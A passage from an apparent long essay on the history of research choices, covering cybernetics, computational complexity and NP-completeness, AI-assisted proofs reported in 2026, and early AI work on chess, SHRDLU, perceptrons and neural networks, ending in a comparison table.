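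Breadth made this harder to fix, but narrowing the field was not enough by itself. In 1987 the society's members decided to concentrate almost entirely on "second-order cybernetics", which treats the observer as part of the system under study. Umpleby reports that membership, which had usually been below 400, fell to about a hundred. Unlike Shannon, who had narrowed his field to a quantity that other people could calculate, the members had narrowed theirs to a point of view.

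### Success under other names

Cybernetics looks more successful when judged by the influence of its ideas rather than the survival of its name. Umpleby traces four lines of descent: computer science and AI, electrical engineering, second-order cybernetics, and the social sciences, including family therapy. A 2016 review of Kline's book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine likewise finds that the independent discipline has largely vanished while many of its concepts remain in use. On this view, the founders chose well, and the lack of university departments doesn't count against them.

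Control engineering supports this view less than it seems to. Harold Black had invented the negative-feedback amplifier at Bell Laboratories in 1927, and in 1932 Harry Nyquist worked out the conditions under which such circuits become unstable. Wiener gave engineers new mathematics for separating signals from noise, but they would have had feedback without him. In anthropology, where Mead and Bateson had the highest hopes for cybernetics, it had fizzled out by the 1970s, according to the History of Anthropology Review. Even where the ideas survived, their dispersal was a drawback, because researchers who do not know their predecessors' work repeat it. Umpleby gives the example of complex-systems research at the Santa Fe Institute, whose writers rarely refer to cybernetics.

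Neural networks are a stronger case. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of the late 1950s added learning to neurons much like those of McCulloch and Pitts, and today's AI systems are its distant descendants. Auerbach argued in 2017 that the cyberneticists had got the philosophy of AI right, even though their rivals, who wrote symbol-manipulating programs, seemed to be making more concrete progress at the time. That is a fair judgement of McCulloch and Pitts, but the methods that made large networks useful came from later research on training and from much faster computers. A funder comparing working programs in 1960 would have had good reason to prefer the symbolic approach.

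McCulloch and Pitts also had an influence they had not planned. Von Neumann used their notation in 1945 to describe the logic of a stored-program computer. In 1951 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that networks of their neurons can recognise exactly those patterns of input that can be built from single symbols by three operations: putting one pattern after another, choosing between patterns, and repeating a pattern any number of times. His theorem became a foundation of automata theory, the mathematics of simple abstract machines, and programmers still search text with a version of his notation. Kleene could use McCulloch and Pitts's neuron without believing that the brain works this way, because they had defined it precisely.

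## Computational complexity: how a definition created shared problems

Seven years before McCulloch and Pitts published their model of the neuron, the Cambridge mathematician Alan Turing defined an imaginary machine for a single proof in logic. Other people later used it to measure how long a computation takes, and then to show that hundreds of seemingly unrelated problems are equally hard. By 1972 theoretical computer science had a paradigm, with exemplars, a common standard and a famous unsolved question.

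### A machine for one proof

The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement in elementary logic is provable. Someone who found one would only have to describe it, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every possible procedure, and in 1936 there was no generally accepted definition of "procedure."

Turing began with what a person does when calculating by hand. The person writes symbols on squared paper, looks at a few squares at a time, and decides what to do next based on those symbols and the person's current state of mind. Turing argued that a person can distinguish only a finite number of symbols and states. His machine therefore replaces the page with a paper tape and the mind with a finite table. It reads one square, and the table determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which state it enters.

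A table is a string of symbols, so one machine can read another's table and imitate it. A program can likewise take any program's text as input, including its own. Suppose a program H could tell whether any program, given any input, ever stops. Someone could then write a program D that reads a program's text, uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H can't exist. Turing used an argument of this kind to show that Hilbert's procedure can't exist either.

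Alonzo Church at Princeton had reached the same conclusion slightly earlier with a different definition. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, found Church's definition unconvincing but accepted Turing's, because Turing had argued from what people do when they calculate. The two definitions turned out to cover exactly the same procedures.

### Counting steps

Turing's definition counts a problem as solvable even if the method takes a trillion years. This hardly mattered in 1936, but it did once people had computers. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, at General Electric's research laboratory, gave the field its name with a 1965 paper, "On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms". They counted the steps a Turing machine takes as its input gets longer, and proved that machines given enough extra time can always solve more problems.

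The exact number of steps needed to solve a problem depends on the machine. To check whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards, a machine with one tape has to move back and forth between the two ends, which takes about n² steps. A machine with two tapes needs only a small multiple of n. If a theorist drew the line between easy and hard somewhere between these two counts, the problem would be hard on one tape and easy on two.

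In the mid-1960s Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently proposed a coarser standard, under which a method is efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. Such a method runs in polynomial time. Ordinary kinds of computer can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, so a problem that is easy by this standard on one is easy on all. The table compares n³ steps with 2ⁿ steps on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

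| Length of input, n | n³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 0.1 milliseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

The line is crude because it counts a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps as efficient and one that takes 1.001ⁿ as inefficient, although the second is far faster on an input of a thousand symbols. Edmonds warned against letting a rigid criterion hold back useful methods that did not meet it. He pointed out that nobody knew how well the simplex method, which industry already relied on, would do by such a criterion.

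### From many puzzles to one

Suppose someone at Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow uses this example in his Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300. But given a list of 300 names, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs in an instant. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

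In 1971 Stephen Cook, at the University of Toronto, proved that every problem in NP can be translated into a single one called satisfiability. This is the problem of deciding whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. Cook took the Turing machine that checks proposed solutions and gave a variable to each statement of the form "square 7 holds a 1 at step 12". The proof is manageable because a Turing machine does so little at each step. What a square holds next depends only on that square and its neighbours, so short formulas can express the machine's rules. Cook joined these formulas and added a clause stating that the machine accepts. The result is a formula of polynomial length that can be true only if some solution passes the check.

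Leonid Levin independently found much the same result in Moscow and published it in 1973, so researchers could probably see at the time that the question was a good one, as they could with phage. Gödel had asked a closely related question in a 1956 letter to von Neumann about how quickly a machine could find proofs. But von Neumann was dying, and the field didn't learn of the letter until the 1980s.

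Richard Karp, at Berkeley, saw that Cook's theorem had consequences for many other problems. If satisfiability can be translated into another problem, then a fast method for that problem would also solve satisfiability, and therefore every problem in NP. The translation is called a reduction, and a problem in NP to which all the others reduce is NP-complete. In 1972 Karp published a list of 21 such problems, including ones about packing, scheduling and finding routes.

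A small reduction shows how two puzzles can be the same. A town has five crossroads, A to E, and five streets, AB, AC, BC, CD and DE. One official wants to place as many kiosks as possible at crossroads, with no street having kiosks at both ends. Mathematicians call a set of crossroads that meets this condition an independent set. Another official wants to place as few cameras as possible at crossroads, with every street having a camera on at least one end. A set of crossroads that meets this second condition is a vertex cover.

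Kiosks can stand at A and D. Three won't fit, because streets join A, B and C to one another, so only one of them can have a kiosk, and only one of D and E can for the same reason. Cameras at the other crossroads, B, C and E, then watch every street. The camera at B watches AB and BC, the one at C watches AC and CD, and the one at E watches DE. This works for any allowed placement of kiosks, because no street has a kiosk at both ends, so every street has a camera at one end or both. Conversely, if cameras watch every street, no street joins two crossroads without cameras, so kiosks can stand at all of those. In a town with n crossroads, k kiosks therefore fit if and only if n − k cameras are enough, so a fast program for either problem solves both.

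Satisfiability reduces to the kiosk problem too. Suppose a formula lists m requirements, each of which can be met in three ways, such as "x, or not y, or z". Each requirement becomes a triangle of streets with a crossroads for each option, and an extra street joins any two crossroads whose options contradict each other, such as x and "not x". Each triangle has room for only one kiosk, which marks an option that will be true, and the extra streets prevent contradictory choices. The formula can be true exactly when m kiosks fit. The Facebook problem therefore reduces to satisfiability, satisfiability to the kiosk problem, and the kiosk problem to the camera problem.

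Delbrück could only hope that what he learned from phage would apply to other organisms. In complexity theory, a reduction is a proof that a result about one problem will transfer to another, and few other young fields have had anything like it.

### What the field gained

Anyone with a new problem could now look for a polynomial-time method, or reduce a known NP-complete problem to the new one and so show that a fast method would be astonishing. Other people could check and use either result. By 1979 Michael Garey and David Johnson could list more than 300 hard problems in the back of their textbook. A cartoon in the book shows an employee telling his boss that he can't find an efficient algorithm, but neither can a long line of famous people. Shimi's remark that a reader can place a complexity paper without knowing its author describes a field organised this way.

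Researchers also shared an open question, whether P equals NP. Most think it doesn't. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two reasons. Many people have failed to find a fast method for satisfiability, and such a method would also solve every other problem in NP. The post calls the second reason more compelling and contrasts NP with a smaller family of 15 to 20 equivalent problems built around 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Many people had also failed to speed up 3SUM, but no theorem like Cook's supported the belief that it couldn't be done.

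### Where the worst case misled

When theorists say that a method takes polynomial time, they mean on every input, including the worst. The guarantee therefore holds no matter who supplies the input. But rare inputs can also disqualify a method that works well on all the others.

Linear programming is the problem of choosing quantities to get the most of something within fixed limits, such as the most profit from limited flour, labour and oven time. With two quantities, the permitted choices form a polygon, and one of its corners is always a best choice. With more quantities, the polygon becomes a polyhedron in many dimensions. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, moves from corner to better neighbouring corner until no neighbour is better. On real problems it usually finishes in a modest number of moves.

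In 1972, the year of Karp's list, Victor Klee and George Minty published "How Good Is the Simplex Algorithm?" Their example starts from a squashed square. The problem is to maximize y, where x lies between 0 and 1 and y lies between x/4 and 1 − x/4. The corners have heights 0, ¼, ¾ and 1. One move up the left side leads from the lowest corner to the highest, but the route along the other three sides also rises at every move. A cube squashed in the same way has a rising path through all 8 corners, and in d dimensions the path passes through all 2ᵈ corners. Klee and Minty chose the numbers so that Dantzig's own rule for choosing the next corner follows this long path, which takes about 10¹⁵ moves with 50 variables.

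Simplex was a bad method by the field's test. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that a different one, the ellipsoid method, solves linear programs in polynomial time, but in practice it was much slower than simplex. The test had therefore ranked the two in the wrong order for practical use. Users kept simplex because they could time it themselves. The search for polynomial methods was still useful, because in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found one that led to software able to compete with simplex.

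Theorists took until 2001 to offer a good explanation of why simplex does so well. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed smoothed analysis, which lets an opponent choose the worst possible input and then adds a small random error to every number. The cost of a method is its average running time over those errors:

smoothed cost = max over inputs A of the average of T(A + σG)

Here T is the running time, G is a set of random numbers and σ is the size of the errors. Spielman and Teng proved that for one version of simplex this quantity is polynomial in the size of the input and in 1/σ. Small errors in inputs like Klee and Minty's almost always remove the structure that makes simplex slow.

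Real inputs don't quite fit this picture either, because most entries in a practical linear program are exactly zero and random errors would make them all nonzero. In her March 2026 talk *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book, or, what theory can learn from practice*, Huiberts still described simplex as much faster than theory could explain. She and her colleagues proved new guarantees from assumptions they found in the user manuals of commercial software.

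### What AI settled in 2026

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released AI solutions to what Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. One began with Warren Hirsch, who asked whether any two corners of a polyhedron with n faces in d dimensions can always be connected by at most n − d simplex moves (original wording in Ziegler 2012). Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded Hirsch's limit by only about 5 per cent, so researchers asked whether some polynomial limit would hold. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, recalls running an online collaboration on this question in 2010. OpenAI's proof shows that no polynomial limit exists. A simplex method that only walks along edges from corner to corner therefore can't run in polynomial time on every input, whatever rule it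 follows.

Huiberts doubts that this matters much in practice. The smallest polyhedron in the proof has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and commercial software doesn't follow the edges exactly. One of its tricks is to shift the limits slightly before starting, and she and her colleagues had already proved that simplex runs in polynomial time with such shifts. Since it can't do so without them, there is now a proof that the trick helps.

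The other result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm depends only on how many quantities and limits there are, whereas Khachiyan's method may need more steps when the numbers have more digits. Kalai also lists a polynomial-time method for finding the best strategy in a class of two-player games that involve chance but no hidden information. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, in the same week, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the first deterministic method that takes time proportional to the size of the input to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points. An AI model had supplied the main ideas.

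In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which researchers had used to derive lower limits for many problems. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that satisfiability with three options per requirement takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the limits derived from it may still be true, but they now need other proofs. The new algorithm also doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem. NP-complete problems are equivalent only by the coarse standard of polynomial time, and translating the travelling salesman problem into satisfiability adds too many variables for the algorithm to help.

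The algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which covers every input that could fit in a computer.

P versus NP is still open. The closest result came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic counterpart that Leslie Valiant had proposed in 1979. The counterpart concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly. The proofs show that permanents cannot be calculated with a number of additions and multiplications that is polynomial in the size of the table. Since about 2000, a research programme called geometric complexity theory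 had approached this question with advanced algebraic geometry, but Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. The proof's last step is a diagonalization, the kind of argument Turing used in 1936.

The result doesn't carry over to P and NP, because ordinary programs can do things with individual bits that additions and multiplications may not capture. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. After the exponential time hypothesis fell, Aaronson lowered his confidence that they differ to 95 per cent from 97, then raised it to 96. Fortnow adds that the formal answer might not settle the practical question. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to run, or the two could differ while existing programs still solve the cases people care about.

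## Early artificial intelligence: games, toy worlds and the perceptron

The founders of artificial intelligence wanted to build or explain thinking in general, but they had nothing like a reduction to prove that a result on one task would carry over to another. They chose small tasks that seemed to need thought and hoped that what worked on them would work elsewhere. Some worked on chess, some on a simulated table of toy blocks, and others on networks of simplified nerve cells. By the early 1970s the networks looked like the worst choice and most researchers had dropped them, but today's AI systems descend from those networks.

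### Chess as a fruit fly

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to explain why he was using an expensive computer at a physics institute to play correspondence chess. He said that chess was the drosophila of artificial intelligence. Geneticists had learned about heredity in general by studying *Drosophila*, the fruit fly that Morgan's group bred, and Kronrod presumably hoped to learn about thinking by studying chess.

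Claude Shannon made the technical case for working on chess in 1950, in the first published article on programming a computer to play it. He argued that the rules and the goal were exact, that the game was neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and that most people thought it required thinking. In 1958 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who were writing some of the first reasoning programs, forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. They also wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons, as part of a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes".

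Checkers and Go also had exact rules, but Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, argues that researchers favored chess largely because of the culture around it. Players already had a notation that a computer could store, a library of recorded games, a numerical rating system and a calendar of tournaments. Many early programmers played chess, and educated people regarded it as a mark of intelligence. According to the Computer History Museum, AI's founders also inherited a philosophical tradition that ranked logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social abilities.

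Shannon's article described a method called minimax. Suppose White is choosing between two moves. After the first, Black's possible replies leave White either 3 points ahead or 1 point behind. After the second, they leave White either level or 1 point ahead. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so the first move is worth −1 and the second is worth 0, and White should play the second. A program applies this reasoning several turns deep and scores the positions it reaches with a formula that counts, for example, 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen.

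No computer can follow every line of play in chess to the end of the game. With 38 legal moves at each turn and 84 turns in a typical master game, there are more than 10¹³² lines. Shannon suggested either examining all moves to a limited depth or following only the promising ones, as people do. He preferred the selective approach and expected the exhaustive one to play slowly and badly, but the exhaustive one was the one he described in detail.

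Programmers soon found a shortcut, alpha–beta pruning. If the program has calculated that White's second move guarantees 0, it can drop the first move as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, without checking Black's other replies. At best this cuts the effective number of choices per turn from 38 to about 6, the square root of 38. A computer six times faster could then look one turn further ahead, without anyone learning anything new about chess.

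Tournaments rewarded this kind of progress. After a program called Chess 4.0 won the American computer championship in the early 1970s with minimax and alpha–beta pruning, researchers almost completely abandoned selective search. The programs' results improved every year, which was useful at a time when much of AI had little to show. In his 1974 *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, McCarthy complained that a newsletter printed tournament scores as though the programs were human players whose insides nobody could examine. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move and what kind of position it could not handle. He called the general fault the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which somebody makes a computer do something new and reports only that the computer did it.

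IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, 39 years after the forecast. It examined 200 million positions a second with 480 custom chips. The match showed that fast search and a well-made scoring formula are enough to beat the best human player, so chess at that level doesn't require general intelligence. The match revealed very little about human thought, since research cited by Ensmenger found that human players seldom looked more than a move or two ahead and relied mainly on recognising patterns. McCarthy wrote that year that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred *Drosophila* for racing, which would have produced some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". IBM took the machine apart after the six-game match and never explained its workings to other researchers' satisfaction.

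Newell and Simon had set two tests for a chess program, whether it won and whether it won for the right reasons. Only the first test produced a score, and researchers worked to improve that score. Ensmenger therefore blames the dominance of minimax more than the game itself, and later events support him. In 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Trained separately on chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, it beat the strongest existing program in each. Chess was a useful model system here because the same method also had to succeed at two other games.

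### Blocks on a table

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that conversed in typed English about a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. It carried out commands, asked for clarification when they were ambiguous, and answered questions about what it had done. One of its strengths was using facts about the table to interpret sentences. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean moving a pyramid that is on a block into the box, or moving a pyramid onto a block that is in the box. SHRDLU could check where the pyramid and block were because it had a complete description of its simulated world.

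Britain's Science Research Council had meanwhile asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. He read and talked to people for two months. The *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973) contains his survey and responses from four scientists. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He thought the work between these two areas was failing. He called this work "building robots", and it included chess and blocks programs.

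Lighthill's main argument rested on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in possibilities that also made Ashby's random search hopeless for large systems. A program with 100 actions at each of 10 steps has 10²⁰ plans to consider. In a small world, programmers could avoid the explosion by writing in what they knew about it. Lighthill admired Winograd's thesis, but pointed out that a large computer and very sophisticated programming had been barely enough for a slow conversation about a table-top. A program for a hospital or a kitchen would need far more knowledge than anyone could list, and the knowledge about blocks would be of no use there.

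Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years, and that their subject was about finding rules of thumb to limit it. He also considered Lighthill's middle category to be basic research that had produced useful tools, such as list-processing languages. His best argument was for robots with real cameras, though it also counts against simulated tables. Until researchers fed machines pictures of actual objects, they had not realised how messy visual input is or how much people tidy a problem before giving it to a computer.

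Lighthill had observed that conventional engineering could already land an aircraft more reliably than a pilot could. McCarthy replied that the system relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that landing on an unprepared dirt strip, with cows and potholes, would need AI. He also thought researchers had learned from chess. Lighthill assumed, as the first programmers had, that a program's chess knowledge lay in its scoring formula, but experiments showed that the choice of which lines to examine mattered more.

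The computer scientist Roger Needham sided with Lighthill and described the disputed middle ground as making machines do "complicated and useless things". Donald Michie, who had founded the AI group at Edinburgh, wrote that choosing the right problem at the right moment was so much part of the art of research that funders should leave it to researchers. He proposed judging researchers by their advances in programming, a test that SHRDLU passed whether or not its methods worked elsewhere.

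Lighthill turned out to be right about transfer. Nobody extended SHRDLU's methods to ordinary conversation, and Winograd later left this line of research. Lighthill's forecasts were less reliable. He thought machine recognition of handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", but a neural network was reading handwritten digits within two decades. His report led British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost ten years.

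### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, devised the perceptron, which uses McCulloch and Pitts's neuron with adjustable connections. The unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total is above a threshold. Rosenblatt's rule changes the weights and threshold only after a mistake. If the unit fails to fire when it should, the rule adds each input to its weight and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit fires when it shouldn't, the rule does the reverse.

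The table shows a unit learning to fire when at least one of two inputs is on. Both weights and the threshold start at 0.

| Inputs | Correct response | Unit's response | Weights afterwards | Threshold afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | Fire | Silent | 1, 0 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | Silent | Fires | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | Fire | Silent | 1, 1 | −1 |
| 0, 0 | Silent | Fires | 1, 1 | 0 |

After these four corrections, the unit gets every case right. Rosenblatt showed that if any set of weights gets every case right, the rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. Newspapers promised much more. An Open University article quotes the *New York Times* on the Navy's hope for a machine that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

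For some tasks no suitable weights exist. The simplest is exclusive-or, in which the unit should fire if exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is t, the unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so 0 ≤ t. It must fire when either input is on alone, so a > t and b > t. Adding these gives a + b > 2t, and 2t ≥ t because t is not negative. The total with both inputs on is therefore above the threshold, and the unit fires when it should not.

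A third unit in the middle solves the problem. If it fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2, the output receives 1 for one active input and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 for two, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two cases. But a person chose what the middle unit does, and Rosenblatt's rule gives the network no way to learn it.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

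Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT and had been at school with Rosenblatt, published *Perceptrons* in 1969 with the mathematician Seymour Papert. J. K. Hawkins had already discussed the exclusive-or limit in a 1961 review, though people often remember the book for proving it. Rosenblatt's machines also had a layer of fixed units between the picture and the adjustable weights, and a fixed unit that receives both inputs overcomes the limit. Minsky and Papert asked how much of a picture these fixed units would need to receive as input.

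For a perceptron to decide whether the number of black squares in a picture is odd, at least one of its fixed units must take input from every square. Suppose there are n squares and no unit takes input from more than k of them. Shuffling the squares doesn't change how many are black, so averaging the perceptron's total over every possible shuffle gives a total that still separates odd from even. This average depends only on the number of black squares, m, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the polynomial must cross the threshold each time m increases by one, which makes n crossings. A polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

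They also proved that if every fixed unit takes input from only a small patch, the machine can't determine whether a figure is in one piece. One example is a figure made of three long parallel lines, with a short bar at each end that joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom one. The figure is connected if the two bars join different pairs of lines and disconnected if they join the same pair. No small patch contains both ends, so each end adds to the total independently of the other, and the task is impossible for the same reason as exclusive-or.

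These theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to machines with several layers would be sterile.

### Did the book end the research?

Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that the field was in trouble well before 1969. Rosenblatt's own 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network. His machine could learn to recognise a square in one place and fail to recognise it elsewhere. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had looked for a way to train two layers and, Widrow recalled, "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". By the mid-1960s Widrow had moved on to adaptive antennas and filters, where his training rule for a single layer worked very well. Engineers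 later used it in modems and to cancel echoes on long-distance telephone lines. A third group, at the Stanford Research Institute, switched to robots controlled by symbol-manipulating programs.

Rosenblatt carried on with less and less money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his agency could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out. A colleague at Cornell remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and attributed their loss to the Mansfield Amendment, so neither of them blamed the book. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

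The book still made a difference. Minsky had been making its arguments at conferences since the late 1950s, so they may have influenced people long before 1969. He and Papert also intended to affect funding. Minsky recalled that the neural network groups were trying to get money for bigger machines, and Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the work. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that the single-layer machine had only been a temporary step, but by then few people were left to develop anything else.

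Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, concludes that the book *Perceptrons* came to look like a refutation of all neural networks because symbolic AI had by then acquired the institutions and the money. This explains how people came to overstate the theorems. It explains less convincingly why researchers left, since Widrow gave technical reasons. Olazaran treats technical superiority as a product of a controversy, not a cause of its outcome, so his approach can't establish whether the people who left were right. He also interviewed people about twenty years after the events, when neural networks were in fashion again.

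### Backpropagation and the 2012 result

A few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a way to train the middle layers. A threshold unit either fires or doesn't, so a slight change to one of its weights usually has no effect, and the trainer can't tell which way to move the weight. Backpropagation replaces this jump with a smooth curve, so a slight change in any weight slightly changes the error at the output. The method calculates how much the error depends on the output units, then on the middle units that feed them, and so on back to the first weights. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

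Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the general method of calculation in Finland in 1970, and Paul Werbos had suggested using it to train models like these in his 1974 thesis. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network to read handwritten digits from postal codes, and it got 95 per cent of the test digits right. Neural networks nevertheless lost favour again in the 1990s and 2000s, when other statistical methods did as well on many tasks and their mathematics was better understood.

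In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They trained their network on 1.2 million labelled pictures for about a week, using two graphics cards made for video games. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Most researchers in computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years.

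### Two explanations of the delay

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives the same explanation for the histories of chess and neural networks. Computing gets steadily cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it, mainly search and learning, eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers keep building in their own knowledge because it helps at first and is satisfying. Sutton judges methods by how well they work, so for him minimax was the right choice for chess. He considers the people who wanted programs to play as humans do bad losers. Ensmenger sees the same events as a distraction because he asks what the programs taught researchers about thinking.

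In all of Sutton's examples, extra computing was enough. General theorem-proving programs of the 1950s and 1960s also relied on search, but Lighthill reported that the combinatorial explosion quickly cancelled out the benefit of faster computers. If each further step of a proof multiplies the work by 100, a computer a thousand times faster gets only one and a half steps further. Knowledge also contributed to the successes. Deep Blue's chips were built for chess, and the 2012 network applied the same small filters across the whole picture, which helps with the shifted squares that Rosenblatt's machine had failed on. Sutton accepts this last piece of built-in structure, but researchers can't tell from his lesson which knowledge to keep in advance.

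In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that an idea can beat a better one because it suits the available hardware and software. Neural networks need many multiplications done at once, but ordinary processors did one thing after another. Graphics chips happened to suit neural networks. In 2012 a team at Google trained a large network on 16,000 processor cores, and a year later another group trained one of the same size on three machines with graphics chips. Hooker's argument can explain why minimax, which ran well on ordinary processors, succeeded so much earlier than neural networks, while Sutton's general trend towards cheaper computing can't.

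Neural networks faced obstacles besides hardware in the 1960s. Rosenblatt and Widrow built special machines for their networks but had no way to train the middle layers. A contributor to an online discussion, *the perceptron controversy*, thinks engineers could have built boards for backpropagation decades earlier, but only at great expense, because early computers kept costs down by reusing a small amount of silicon for everything. The 2012 network also needed more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody could have collected before the internet. The word "lottery" makes hardware sound more accidental than it is, since chip companies began designing for neural networks once there was a market.

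### The choice as it looked in 1970

Training the 2012 network took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1970, the Control Data 7600, performed perhaps 10 million a second. At that speed the training would have taken about 1,600 years, so no funder in 1970 could have bought that result.

The 1989 digit reader was far smaller. It had about 65,000 connections and was trained on about 168,000 examples, counting repeats. At about six operations per connection for each example, training took about 65 billion operations, which the 1970 machine could have done in just under two hours. The machine was therefore fast enough for a program to learn to read handwritten digits before Lighthill declared the task out of reach, but researchers lacked the training method and would have had to collect several thousand examples.

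Nobody in 1970 could have known how close that method was. Leaving was a good decision for someone like Widrow, who had searched for it for years and had a successful alternative. But the field as a whole was wrong to treat theorems about one layer as if they applied to all networks, and Block said so at the time. A few grants the size of those from the Office of Naval Research would have cost very little compared with ARPA's spending on symbolic AI.

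Supporters of almost any abandoned project can say the same, and Denicoff had often heard researchers plead for "one more year". The difference here, which a funder could have seen, was that the field had a single, clearly stated problem whose solution would have reopened the whole approach. Hawkins had pointed out in 1961 that networks with middle layers can compute any logical function but that nobody knew how to train them, and Rosenblatt and Widrow had both identified the same gap.

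## What the choices that paid off had in common

Neural networks were worth a small grant in 1970 because everyone could see which step was missing. Few of the other cases had such a clear sign that the problem was worth pursuing, and a trait that seems decisive in one case often appears in another that failed.

| Choice and question | Object | Feedback | Constraint from existing data | Transfer | Neglected | Outcome |
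|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage: how do genes copy themselves? | Seven viruses of one bacterium | Overnight, clear counts | Loose | Strong | Chemistry, dormant viruses | Helped found molecular biology |
| *Phycomyces*: how does a cell sense light? | A fungus | Crosses took months, results ambiguous | Loose | Weak | Genetics and biochemistry, early on | Light sensor not identified by 1981 |
| Double helix: what shape is DNA? | DNA fibres and models | Days or weeks, clear | Tight | Not needed | How the strands untwist | Solved in 1953 |
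| Comma-less code: how do bases specify amino acids? | Abstract three-letter words | None for five years | Only the number 20 | None to cells | Chemistry | Wrong |
| Cell-free extract: what does protein synthesis need? | Broken bacteria | Fast, clear counts | Moderate | Strong | Theories of the code | First word of the code, 1961 |
| Information theory: how fast can messages pass through noise? | An idealised channel | Exact distance from capacity | Tight, since noise is measurable | Strong in engineering | Meaning | Codes near the limit by 1993 |
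| Cybernetics: what do animals and machines share? | Brains, machines, societies | Mostly argument | Loose | Often claimed, seldom tested | Shared tests | Field dispersed, ideas survived |
| Complexity: which problems have fast methods? | Turing machines | Clear once there is a proof | None needed | Proved by reductions | Typical inputs | A paradigm by 1972 |
| Chess: how does thinking work? | Game-playing programs | Fast, but only about who won | Loose | Poor for decades | How people choose moves | Champion beaten in 1997 |
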